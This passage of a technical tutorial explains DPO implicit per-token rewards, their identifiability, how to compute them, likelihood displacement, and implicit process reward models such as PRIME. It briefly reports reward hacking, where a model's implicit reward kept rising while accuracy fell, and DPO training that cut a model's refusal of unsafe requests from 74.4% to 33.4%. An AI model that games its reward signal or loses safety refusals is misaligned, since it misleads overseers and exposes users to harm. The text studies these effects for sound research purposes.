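The reference model also decides where zero lies, which matters to anyone who takes a negative score as a bad sign. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average log ratio over tokens drawn from the reference model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]=-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

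The right side is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO starts. These responses then resemble the reference model's output, so their average implicit reward has to fall below zero. In the paper's run on Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both declined during training while the gap between them grew. Without the initial fine-tuning, the rewards of the preferred summaries stayed above zero. A token in a response that people liked can therefore easily have a negative reward.

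Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, change the reference during reinforcement learning. They score possible next tokens by comparing their reward model with the policy that wrote the current batch, instead of with the fixed fine-tuned model. They do this to reduce variance and to keep the scores in line with what the policy currently writes, but a token's score can then change from batch to batch because the policy has changed.

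### Many models that fit the same pairs

So far we have assumed that the trained model is optimal for the true reward. Real training uses a limited set of pairs, and the DPO loss constrains only the difference between the summed log ratios of the two responses in each pair. Suppose the dataset consists of many judgements of "aa" against "bb", people pick "aa" 75% of the time, the reference model gives every token probability ½, and β = 1. Each model in the table fits these data perfectly.

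| Model | Scores in "aa" | Scores in "bb" | Predicted wins of "aa" over "ab" | Predicted wins of "aa" over "ba" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | 0.288, 0.405 | −0.405, 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Differs from the reference only at the first token | 0.405, 0 | −0.693, 0 | 50% | 75% |
| Differs only at the second token | 0, 0.405 | 0, −0.693 | 75% | 50% |
| Gives a the same probability everywhere | 0.237, 0.237 | −0.312, −0.312 | 63% | 63% |
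| Separate logits for each prefix, trained by gradient descent | 0.299, 0.153 | −0.428, −0.219 | 58% | 67% |

This ambiguity is worse than the freedom to redistribute a reward, because here the models differ. The optimal model generates "aa" half the time, and the other four generate it about 38 to 40% of the time. They also assign different probabilities to the responses that nobody judged.

The last two rows show the effect of architecture. A network that can only learn "a is better than b", regardless of position, has to split the credit evenly. The model in the last row has separate logits for each prefix, starts from the reference model and takes small training steps. Its first token gets about twice the credit of its second, because the winning a and the losing b compete for probability after the same prefix. The second tokens of the two responses follow different prefixes, so their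 updates don't reinforce each other.

The split of credit between tokens also depends on when training stops. If "aa" against "bb" had a single label, the loss would keep falling, and in the model with separate logits the first a's share of the credit for "aa" would go from two thirds to close to half. In a large network the changes are harder to predict. *Se-DPO* tracked the per-token log ratios during an ordinary DPO run and found only limited overlap between the 20% of tokens with the largest absolute values early in training and the top 20% at the end.

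Real networks plausibly divide the credit better than these toy models do, because a network uses the same weights for thousands of pairs. Training repeatedly pushes up words that appear mostly in winning responses, while the pushes on words common in both winners and losers largely cancel. But training also pushes up anything that goes along with winning, including a cheerful opening or a bulleted list. For this reason, Gao and colleagues, who study models trained on whether the final answer is right, call the scores of single tokens "weakly identified". They warn that the scores may reflect formatting that happens to accompany correct answers rather than the quality of a step.

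### What identifiability theory says

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour or from judgements about behaviour. Theorists in this field study which rewards remain possible when data are unlimited, so their results apply even to a developer who has a preference label for every pair of responses.

The result closest to DPO is in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). The paper assumes that people compare complete sequences and make mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry formula. These comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur, up to potential-based shaping. The theorem requires the potential to have the same value at every starting point, because people may compare sequences with different starts. DPO pairs always share a prompt, so the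 potential's starting value can differ between prompts.

The theorem depends on people sometimes preferring the worse response. If the better response won every time, comparisons would reveal only an order. A 75% win rate for "aa" over "bb" implies a smaller gap in reward than a 99% win rate would. Skalse and colleagues note that the size of the gap can be recovered this way under Bradley-Terry noise but not under many other kinds, and that doing so requires the exact frequency for every pair. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair.

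Cao and colleagues study what an observer can learn from a policy instead of from comparisons, and they count the free numbers. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, a reward has $nm$ numbers. A policy supplies only $n(m-1)$ independent numbers, because its probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the reward keeps one free number per state. The two-token example has three states, six rewards and three free numbers. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends their theorem to continuous states and actions, where the only freedom left is again shaping, plus arbitrary changes on steps that the optimal policy never takes.

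Cao and colleagues also show how to recover the reward, up to a constant, by observing the best policy for it in two sufficiently different environments or under two discount rates. Text generation provides neither, since appending a token always has the same effect and developers usually don't discount. A second reference model doesn't help, because shaping leaves the optimal model unchanged for every reference model. Another of their results needs only one environment but assumes that the reward for an action in a state never changes with time. It also requires every state to be reachable in the same number of steps. Text generation doesn't meet this condition, because a prefix of two tokens can occur only after exactly two steps.

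### Data that would narrow the gap

More pairs of whole responses can help narrow down the many models that fit the same preferences, and pairs that branch from a shared prefix are especially useful. In a comparison of "aa" with "ab", the first a appears in both and drops out of the loss. If "aa" wins 75% of the time, the log ratios of the two second tokens must differ by 1.099, and because their probabilities add up to 1, this fixes them at 0.405 and −0.693. Adding comparisons of "ba" with "bb" and "aa" with "bb" would determine all six log ratios. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, there are 2.5 billion two-token responses, and a complete set needs only one pair fewer than that, so a developer has to choose where to branch.

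When two responses differ in a single span, such as "It is Canberra." and "It is Sydney.", the terms for the text before the span cancel in the loss. The terms for the text after it don't cancel, even when that text is identical, because it follows different words. Training could therefore lower the probability of the full stop after "Sydney" without changing the probability of "Sydney" itself.

These pairs all compare complete responses, so none of them limits the freedom to reshape the reward. Judgements about parts of responses can limit it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people could compare arbitrary fragments, including a single step against nothing, their choices would determine the reward for every possible step. However, a person may have no stable opinion about whether the words "It is" are worth more than no text. Gao and colleagues avoid that question by labelling each prefix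 according to whether the response it came from ended correctly, which improved their model's ability to find faulty steps. These labels estimate the chance of success from each prefix, and that chance depends on which model continues it.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

*Se-DPO* concedes that shaping means the token-level reward is not unique, and defends the log ratio as a convention that anyone can reproduce from the same trained model and reference model. Course notes titled *Reward Shaping* point out that using the value function itself as the potential makes the new value function zero everywhere. The log ratio is the reward that results when the potential is the soft value, and the theorem by Cao and colleagues implies that it is the only reward with the same optimal model whose soft value is zero everywhere.

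Other conventions are possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that shaping does not change the likelihood of the observed behaviour, so fitting alone cannot determine the reward, and adds a normalisation to select one. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses a least-squares criterion. These conventions can assign different rewards to the same step and still give the same best policy.

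That agreement is enough for many purposes. Skalse and colleagues say that an application tolerates an ambiguity if every reward the data allow leads to the same result. Finding the best policy in a fixed environment tolerates the ambiguity left by Bradley-Terry comparisons. A developer who wants a good model, and will use the log ratios as rewards with the same reference model and β, therefore doesn't need the "true" reward of each token. The advantage is also the same for every reward in the class, so shaping doesn't matter to someone who needs only advantages. But this reasoning assumes that the trained model is close to optimal, so it doesn't cover the models in the earlier table that fit "aa" against "bb" and are wrong elsewhere.

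### When it does harm

The guarantee depends on the sum over the whole response, and several common steps change that sum. One is discounting, which multiplies each reward by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. Under the true reward, "ab" and "ba" are equally bad, and their log ratios both sum to −0.405. With γ = 0.9, "ab" gets 0.288 − 0.9·0.693 = −0.336, while "ba" stays at −0.405. The response that starts well and then fails now scores higher, because discounting shrinks its later penalty but not its early credit. In a long response with γ = 0.99, a penalty 200 tokens later counts for only about 13% of its size. Shaping for a discounted problem should add $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$, but a DPO model's log ratio has the undiscounted form.

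Clipping every score to between −0.5 and 0.5, perhaps to keep training stable, has a similar effect. It gives "ab" 0.288 − 0.5 = −0.212 and again leaves "ba" at −0.405. Token weights also stop the state terms from cancelling, as *Se-DPO* acknowledges in a footnote about its own loss.

Using the scores to detect errors loses the protection of the sum, since the reader looks at one token at a time. A cut-off at −0.8 would flag the wrong b in "ab" if the reference model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, but would miss it at 0.5. The choice among models that fit the data can even change which token looks like the error. In "bb" the mistake is the first b, since nothing after it can earn a reward. But the model that differs from its reference only at the second token scores the first b at 0 and the harmless second b at −0.693, and it predicts the judgements of "aa" against "bb" as well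 as the optimal model does.

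## Computing the per-token scores

To score a response, a developer needs a trained model, a reference model and the text. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the two models.
2. Convert the prompt and the response to tokens once, and run both models on those same tokens.
3. At each position in the response, take the log-probability that each model gave to the token that comes next.
4. Subtract the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's, and multiply the difference by β.
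5. If necessary, combine the token scores into a score for a step, a prefix or the whole response.

Each model needs only one pass over the text because neither has to generate anything. That pass also produces probabilities for every other token in the vocabulary, so the developer can score alternatives to the tokens in the response.

### Which reference model

The natural reference is the model that DPO training started from, because the DPO loss uses that model. With any other reference, the token scores don't add up to the implicit reward that training fitted to people's choices. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn questions into database queries. They fine-tuned for four epochs (passes through the data) and used the checkpoint with the best development-set accuracy as the reference.

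Comparing the DPO model with an earlier model, such as the pretrained one, includes the effects of fine-tuning in the scores. If fine-tuning taught the model to begin its answers with "Sure", that word gets a high score even if the preference data had no effect on it.

In reinforcement learning, the current policy can also serve as the reference, and Gao and colleagues use it this way to reduce variance. A fixed reference would require weighting each sampled token by the reference's probability divided by the policy's, and these weights become erratic as the policy moves away from the reference. With the current policy as the reference, every weight is 1. On five sets of maths problems, their 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 16.7% with the current policy as reference and 15.2% with the fine-tuned model. A small Llama model scored 4.8% and 3.8%, respectively. They report no spread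 across repeated runs, so gaps of about a point are modest evidence. With this reference, the score measures how the reward model differs from the current policy at each token, so it shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the reward model, regardless of the text's quality.

### β, training data and stopping time

After training, doubling β doubles every score but doesn't change which tokens are above or below zero. During training, β affects what the model learns, because a model trained at β = 0.05 needs log ratios twice as large as one trained at 0.1 to express the same preference. Liu and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on a benchmark with 1,534 development questions. When the responses were bare queries, accuracy went from 58.8% before DPO to 57.6%, 59.0% and 57.8% respectively, differences small enough to be noise. When the responses also contained step-by-step reasoning, accuracy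 rose from 57.4% to about 62% at all three settings.

The form of the responses therefore mattered more than β. DPO lowered the accuracy of six of the ten models tested when the responses were bare queries, but improved all ten when the responses included reasoning. The implicit reward also picked out the correct response of a pair more accurately when the responses contained reasoning.

The developer must also decide whose responses to train on. Liu and colleagues sampled them from the fine-tuned model, ran each query on the database, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. Questions that the model always or never got right produced no pair, so 9,428 training questions gave only about 1,500 to 2,500 pairs. Gao and colleagues did the same with five sampled solutions per problem. Their reward model then learned from the kind of text it would score during reinforcement learning,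 but this text covers a narrow range of formats. Ready-made preference datasets require no sampling, but their responses come from other people or models.

Longer training doesn't always give better scores. In the bare-query runs, which lasted eight epochs, accuracy peaked and then fell. After DPO the queries were 27% longer, and 19.6% of them would not run, up from 2.0%. In one of the broken queries, an incorrect token that never occurred in the training data received an exceptionally high score. Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy on held-out problems therefore seems safer than choosing it by the DPO loss. The choice also affects which tokens score highest, since these change during training.

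### The average score depends on who wrote the text

Scores have a predictable average sign, which has nothing to do with quality. Over tokens drawn from the reference model, the average is the negative divergence given earlier, $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, so it is never positive. Over tokens drawn from the trained model, it is never negative:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]=\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\ge 0$$

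Both signs follow from $\log u\le u-1$ for every positive $u$. With $u=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the average of $\log u$ under the reference model is at most $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)-\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)=1-1=0$. Swapping the two models shows that the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under the trained model is at least 0. The signs hold in every state, so they also hold for the average sum over a whole response.

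At the start of the two-token example, the scores of a and b are 0.288 and −0.405. The average score is −0.059 under the reference model, which picks each token half the time, and +0.057 under the optimal model, which picks a two thirds of the time. A response from the trained model will therefore tend to score higher than one from the reference model, even when the two are equally good.

These averages also help with interpreting training curves. At the end of each epoch, Liu and colleagues sampled responses from the current model and averaged their implicit rewards. In the bare-query runs, this average kept rising while accuracy fell, which they call reward hacking. By the formula above, the average is β times the model's divergence from the reference (approximately, because they sampled only from the 32 most likely tokens). So the rising curve shows that the model kept moving away from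 its starting point, whether or not it was improving. When the responses included reasoning, the average levelled off when accuracy did.

### Why preferred responses become less likely

The reference model stays fixed during DPO, so a response's likelihood falls exactly when its implicit reward falls. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall in their Reddit experiment to the implicit reward having a negative average under the reference model, which had been fine-tuned on the preferred summaries. Without that fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend. The argument is exact only if the fine-tuned model reproduces the distribution of preferred responses. It also predicts only an average, so it can't be used to identify which responses or tokens will fall.

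Later work found that the effect can be large even in models that have skipped fine-tuning. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Sometimes the lost probability went to a word with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely.

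Their explanation comes from how a network represents words. The last layer stores a vector for each token and multiplies it with the network's internal summary of the text to get the token's logit. A DPO step moves the summary in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. In an invented one-dimensional example, suppose the vectors are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If "No" is the winner and "Never" the loser, the direction is positive, so a step might raise the summary by 0.5. The logit of "Yes" then rises by 0.5, while those of "No" and "Never" fall by 0.5 and 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown, which lowers the loss, but the model is now also more likely to answer "Yes".

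For longer responses, Razin and colleagues show that the danger grows as the network's internal representations of the two responses become more similar. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose responses had the most similar representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss.

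A few extreme tokens seem to account for much of the fall. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) computed log ratios, without the factor β, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Most tokens scored between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest score in each response was typically around −10, meaning the token had become about 22,000 times less likely. The minimum of a long response will naturally be more extreme than a typical token, but with a gap this large, one token can outweigh dozens of others in a sum. Im and colleagues then added a penalty on changes in the pair's combined length-normalised probability. The penalty moved the outliers towards zero, left the other scores mostly unchanged, and improved both the model's responses and its results on general benchmarks, so the model did not need the most negative scores to produce good text.

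Researchers have proposed several other causes. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, attribute the fall to the dominant influence of rejected responses on the loss, while *BPO* (2025) attributes it to a mismatch in difficulty between the two parts of the task. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that updates for one response also affect responses with similar meanings elsewhere in the dataset. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that, in its setting, the preferred response always becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, but the likelihood of both can still fall. These explanations are compatible, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes the theory as incomplete. The fall may do the most harm in maths because, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference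 Alignment* (2026) notes, only a few responses are correct, so a loss of likelihood on one is harder to make up on others.

### From tokens to steps and prefixes

Let $\ell_t$ be the score of token $t$, with β included. There are five common ways to report it:

- the single token, $\ell_t$
- the step sum, which adds $\ell_t$ over the tokens of one sentence or reasoning step
- the prefix sum, $S_t=\ell_1+\dots+\ell_t$
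- the length-normalised mean, $S_t/t$
- the difference between the scores of successive prefixes.

If the scores are true advantages, the prefix sum measures how much the response's expected reward has changed since the start. The step sum measures the change during one step, which is what is needed to find the first mistake.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 3 × 4 − 5?" and the response is "First 12. Then 8. Answer 8." The correct result is 7, so the response goes wrong in its middle sentence. The log-probabilities in the table are invented, and β = 1.

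| Token | Reference log-probability | Trained log-probability | Score | Prefix sum | Prefix mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 12 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +0.6 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| . | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Then | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 8 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| . | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Answer | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
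| 8 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| . | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.01 |

The three step sums are 0.8, −0.5 and −0.4. A rule that flags the first step below zero correctly flags the middle sentence, which contains the mistake. The prefix sums at the ends of the sentences are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1, so the same rule flags the last sentence instead, because credit for the correct "12" keeps the second sum above zero. Gao and colleagues scored steps separately for this reason, and it helped in their tests.

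Taking differences between successive prefix sums simply gives back the token scores. Differences between successive means behave differently:

$$\frac{S_t}{t}-\frac{S_{t-1}}{t-1}=\frac{1}{t}\left(\ell_t-\frac{S_{t-1}}{t-1}\right)$$

A token now gets credit only if it scores above the average so far, and later tokens have less influence. The wrong "8" in the middle sentence lowers the mean by 0.165. The same deviation from the average at token 500 would lower the mean by less than 0.002.

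Summed scores grow in magnitude with response length. If the trained and reference models have an average divergence of 0.02 per token at β = 1, the summed score for responses from the reference model averages −2 at 100 tokens and −10 at 500. Dividing by length removes this trend, but one serious error in a long response then barely changes the score. Gao and colleagues use the mean to train their scorer on prefixes, with β = 10 instead of the 0.05 they use for sums. In reinforcement learning, they use differences between unnormalised sums, divided by the standard deviation of the prefix sums in the batch.

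### Common implementation errors

The two models must use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer keeps "Canberra" as a single token and the other splits it in two, the models' scores can be compared over the whole word but not token by token. Even with a single tokenizer, tokenizing the prompt and the response separately can produce different tokens at the boundary than tokenizing them together. When a model generated the response, keeping its original tokens is safer than tokenizing the text again.

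Chat models take input formatted with a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Both models should receive the same template, and ideally both should have been trained with it. Otherwise the scores of the first few tokens may mostly reflect how much training each model had with the format.

The end-of-response token also needs a score, because without it the per-token scores don't add up to the implicit reward. Its score also rewards or penalizes stopping at that point, which matters when a response ends too early. If the two models learned different end tokens, this token can get a very large score unrelated to the content.

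Software usually processes several responses at once and fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, which must not count towards any sum or mean. Many developers use the end marker as the padding token. Code that removes padding by looking for that token also deletes the real end marker, so it should use the length of each response instead.

Tokens that both models consider almost certain have scores close to zero, and rounding can determine their sign. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, and the next lower value is about 0.996. Converting the logits to 32-bit numbers and computing log-probabilities directly from them avoids most of this error. Even so, the share of tokens with positive scores is an unreliable measure, since many of those scores may be noise.

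Two checks catch most of these mistakes. Scoring the reference model against itself should give zero at every token. With enough responses sampled from each model's full distribution, the average score should be negative for the reference model's text and positive for the trained model's.

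## Training a step scorer from outcome labels

In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, so developers don't need people to compare responses. This gives each response one label, right or wrong. Developers also want to score every reasoning step with a process reward model, but step labels take far more work to produce. Math-Shepherd labels a step automatically by sampling several continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. For a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step, it generates 80 continuations.

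In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) do without step labels by training a model's log ratio to predict whether the final answer is right, then reading the same ratio step by step. They call the result an implicit process reward model. Other authors use the term more loosely. For example, *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) applies it to any method that infers step rewards without step labels, including methods in which a model grades itself.

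### The proposition and its proof

As before, let $S_t$ be the prefix sum, which adds up the log ratios of the first $t$ tokens with β included. The score of the whole response is $r_\theta(y)=S_T$. The central proposition is that

$$S_t=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r_\theta(y')/\beta}\right]$$

Here $y'$ consists of the first $t$ tokens of $y$ followed by a completion from the reference model. The prefix sum is therefore a particular kind of average of the scores the response could still receive.

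For the proof, note that $e^{r_\theta(y')/\beta}$ is a product with one factor $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ per token. The first $t$ factors are the same for every continuation, and their product is $e^{S_t/\beta}$. It remains to show that the other factors average to 1. At the last token, in any state $s$, the average is

$$\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=1$$

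So the last factor drops out, and the same argument removes each earlier factor in turn, back to position $t$. Yuan and colleagues prove this by induction.

In the two-token example, the optimal model gives the first "a" a score of 0.288. The reference model completes "a" to "aa" or "ab" with equal probability, and these responses have total scores of 0.693 and −0.405, so the formula also gives ln(½·2 + ½·0.667) = 0.288.

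Yuan and colleagues call $S_t$ a Q-value and define a step's reward as the Q-value after the step minus the Q-value before it, which is the sum of the step's own log ratios. (The formula printed in the paper adds up two neighbouring terms, but the subtraction leaves only one.)

### What kind of average it is

Yuan and colleagues describe $S_t$ as an exact expectation of the outcome reward, but it is an exponential average, which gives more weight to high scores. Suppose a scorer gives every correct response a score of 1 and every wrong one 0, and the reference model has some chance of finishing a given prefix correctly. (A real log ratio would shift both scores by a constant for each prompt, which moves every average equally.)

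| Chance of a correct finish | Ordinary average | Exponential average, β = 1 | Exponential average, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.935 | 0.995 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.620 | 0.965 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.770 |

At β = 0.05, the value that Yuan and colleagues use, a prefix from which the reference model almost always fails still scores 0.770. The average is therefore close to the best possible outcome. For small β it is roughly 1 + β log p, where p is the chance of a correct finish. A step's score is then roughly β times the logarithm of the factor by which the step changes p. At β = 0.05, a mistake that cuts p from 90% to 1% scores −0.225.

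Yuan and colleagues also prove that $S_t$ lies between the average and the maximum of the scores, approaching the average as β becomes very large and the maximum as β becomes very small. Math-Shepherd's two kinds of label correspond to these extremes, since a step gets either the share of its continuations that succeed or a 1 if any succeeds. Yuan and colleagues argue that the share is too low because a weak model fails on hard problems, that the maximum is too high, and that a value in between could be more accurate, though it could still be further from the truth than one of them. The limits also assume that the scores stay fixed as β changes, which is impossible for scores that are log ratios. $S_0$ is zero at the start of a response, so the exponential average of all the scores must be zero, and a given set of unequal scores satisfies this for only one β.

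### Comparison with the soft Bellman equations

The proposition and the soft Bellman equations agree when the only reward is $r_\theta(y)$, given at the last token. The soft value of each prefix then equals the exponential average above, so $S_t$ is a soft value. The log ratio of the next token is the change in that value, which is the soft advantage.

But the proposition can't show that the scores track correctness, because it holds for any two language models with the same vocabulary, whereas the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues starts from a true reward and a model that is optimal for it. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. They write that their reward does not come from the optimal policy of the penalised objective, despite the resemblance to DPO.

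The soft Bellman equations and the proposition's average also differ when chance affects what happens next, as it does for an agent that uses a website. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The soft Bellman equations take the ordinary average over chance outcomes and give 0.5. The proposition's average handles chance outcomes as if they were token choices and gives 0.965 at β = 0.05, which is almost the value of a certain success.

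### Training on pairs and on single responses

Any loss that uses $r_\theta(y)$ as its score produces a step scorer of this kind. With DPO, the developer pairs a correct and an incorrect response to the same problem. Cross-entropy needs only single responses with a label $l$, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}=-\,l\,\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(y)\big)-(1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\theta(y))\big)$$

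The negative gradient of the loss with respect to each token's log-probability is $\beta\,(l-\sigma(r_\theta(y)))$. As with DPO, it is the same for every token in a response.

The two-token example shows how differences between tokens still arise. It uses β = 1, separate logits for each prefix, a step size of 1 and a scorer that starts as a copy of the reference model. Only "aa" is correct. The first training response is "ab", with label 0. Its score is 0 and σ(0) = 0.5, so the force is −0.5. The chosen token's logit changes by the force times (1 − the token's probability), and the other token's logit changes by the opposite amount. At the first position, the logit of a falls by 0.25 and that of b rises by 0.25. After the prefix "a", the logit of b falls by 0.25 and that of a rises by 0.25. The next training response is "aa", with label 1.

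| Token | After training on "ab" | After training on "aa" as well |
|---|---|---|
| First a | −0.281 | 0.068 |
| First b | 0.219 | −0.073 |
| a after "a" | 0.219 | 0.349 |
| b after "a" | −0.281 | −0.540 |

After one update, the scorer penalises both tokens of "ab" equally, and "ba" and "bb" have gained 0.219 although they are also wrong. The second update removes the penalty on the first a, because a correct response also starts with a. Nearly all the penalty is now on the b that made "ab" wrong. The scorer can locate the mistake here because the two responses diverge at that token. In long solutions that share few words, it can locate mistakes only if the network generalises across problems.

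Cross-entropy also has a difficulty that DPO avoids. For any prompt, the average of $\exp(r_\theta/\beta)$ over the reference model's responses is always 1, so the scorer can't give high scores to everything the reference model writes. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, its correct solutions can score at most β log 2 on average, or 0.035 at β = 0.05. A single long solution can score much higher because the reference model gives it a tiny probability. The logistic function turns 0.035 into 0.509, but the loss pushes the output towards 1 for every correct solution, so $\sigma(r_\theta)$ isn't an estimate of the probability that an answer is right.

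Cui and colleagues point out that, for this reason, the cross-entropy loss can't reach its minimum of zero. They describe the resulting error as a constant for each prompt, which cancels in reinforcement learning when they compare responses to the same prompt. In their 96-step pilot run, average accuracy on maths tests was 32.4% with a scorer trained with DPO and 32.3% with one trained with cross-entropy. They chose cross-entropy because it uses less memory.

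### The MATH experiments

Yuan and colleagues collected 33,000 maths problems and sampled eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They also used this model as the reference and as the starting point for the scorer. They tested the scorer on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The test used best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N solutions and the scorer picks one, with N set to 4, 16 or 64. Each solution got the score of its lowest-scoring step.

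The table shows percent accuracy for three generators at N = 64 and the average over all nine combinations of generator and N. Yuan and colleagues retrained Math-Shepherd and AutoPSV, another automatic labelling method, on their own data. KTO and cross-entropy are losses for single labelled responses, while NCA uses pairs.

| Scorer | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
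| None (one solution) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Implicit, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| Implicit, NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Implicit, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| AutoPSV, retrained | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 | 45.7 |
| Reference model's log-probabilities alone | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |

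Yuan and colleagues write that all their variants beat the baselines, but KTO only ties with AutoPSV and is behind Math-Shepherd. The best open process reward models they tried averaged 49.1%, though those models had different training data. A single accuracy measured on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, so cross-entropy's 0.6-point lead over Math-Shepherd is negligible. DPO's 2.6-point lead is more convincing because DPO beat Math-Shepherd in eight of the nine combinations and tied in the other.

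Collecting data and training took about 38 times as much computation for Math-Shepherd as for the implicit scorer trained with cross-entropy. The implicit scorer takes more computation to use, because the reference model also has to process every solution. Best-of-N with an ordinary scorer took 67% as much total computation as with the implicit scorer for the smallest generator, and 91% as much for the largest.

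Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the last row of the table, had no training on these outcome labels, but its plain log-probabilities still raised the average from 39.1% to 45.8%, more than half of the gain from the best implicit scorer. Removing the reference model from the DPO scorer, in training and in use, left the average almost unchanged at 50.3%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the reference model already gives good steps a high probability, so dividing by that probability lowers their scores. They justify the removal by treating the reference as uniform, so that its log-probability is constant and cancels. The cancellation is exact only between steps with the same number of tokens, because a uniform model's log-probability falls with every token. In this test, the probability of the text accounted for much of the gain, and the comparison with a reference model added little.

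Training also made the DPO and cross-entropy models worse at solving problems themselves. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of MATH problems, its DPO version 25.8%, and its cross-entropy version 28.6%. Only the KTO version improved, to 46.6%, and it was the worst scorer. If training had reached the optimal model for a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one at β = 0.05, it would have multiplied the odds of a correct answer by $e^{20}$, about 485 million. These models are far from that optimum, so their log ratios can't be soft advantages for correctness, even though the ratios rank solutions usefully.

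Further experiments varied the training data and the way of choosing an answer:

- Majority voting picks the answer that the most solutions agree on. Cross-entropy and KTO scorers did worse than plain voting by themselves, but better when the scores served as weights for the votes. In this combination, cross-entropy was the best of the four losses.
- Adding more responses per problem helped more than adding problems. With two responses per problem, DPO had too few pairs to learn well, while cross-entropy was useful even with one.
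- General and coding prompts brought no consistent gain, and neither did replacing half of the solutions with ones from a base model.
- Extra training on Math-Shepherd's step labels left the average at about 50%. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since these labels were noisy and their training method may not have been the best one.

### Refreshing the scorer during reinforcement learning

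A fixed scorer becomes less reliable as the policy (the model in training) starts to write text that the scorer has never seen. Updating a process reward model would normally require new step labels in every round. An implicit one needs only the right-or-wrong grades that reinforcement learning already collects. Cui and colleagues use this in a method called PRIME. The policy, the scorer and the reference model all start as copies of the same fine-tuned model, so at first every log ratio is zero. Each round then runs as follows:

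1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts, and a program grades them against the known answers or a set of tests.
2. The software keeps only prompts on which the share of correct responses falls in a middle range.
3. The scorer and the reference model process the responses, which gives a log ratio for every token.
4. One cross-entropy update on the new grades refreshes the scorer.
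5. A PPO update changes the policy, using the log ratios from step 3 and the grades.

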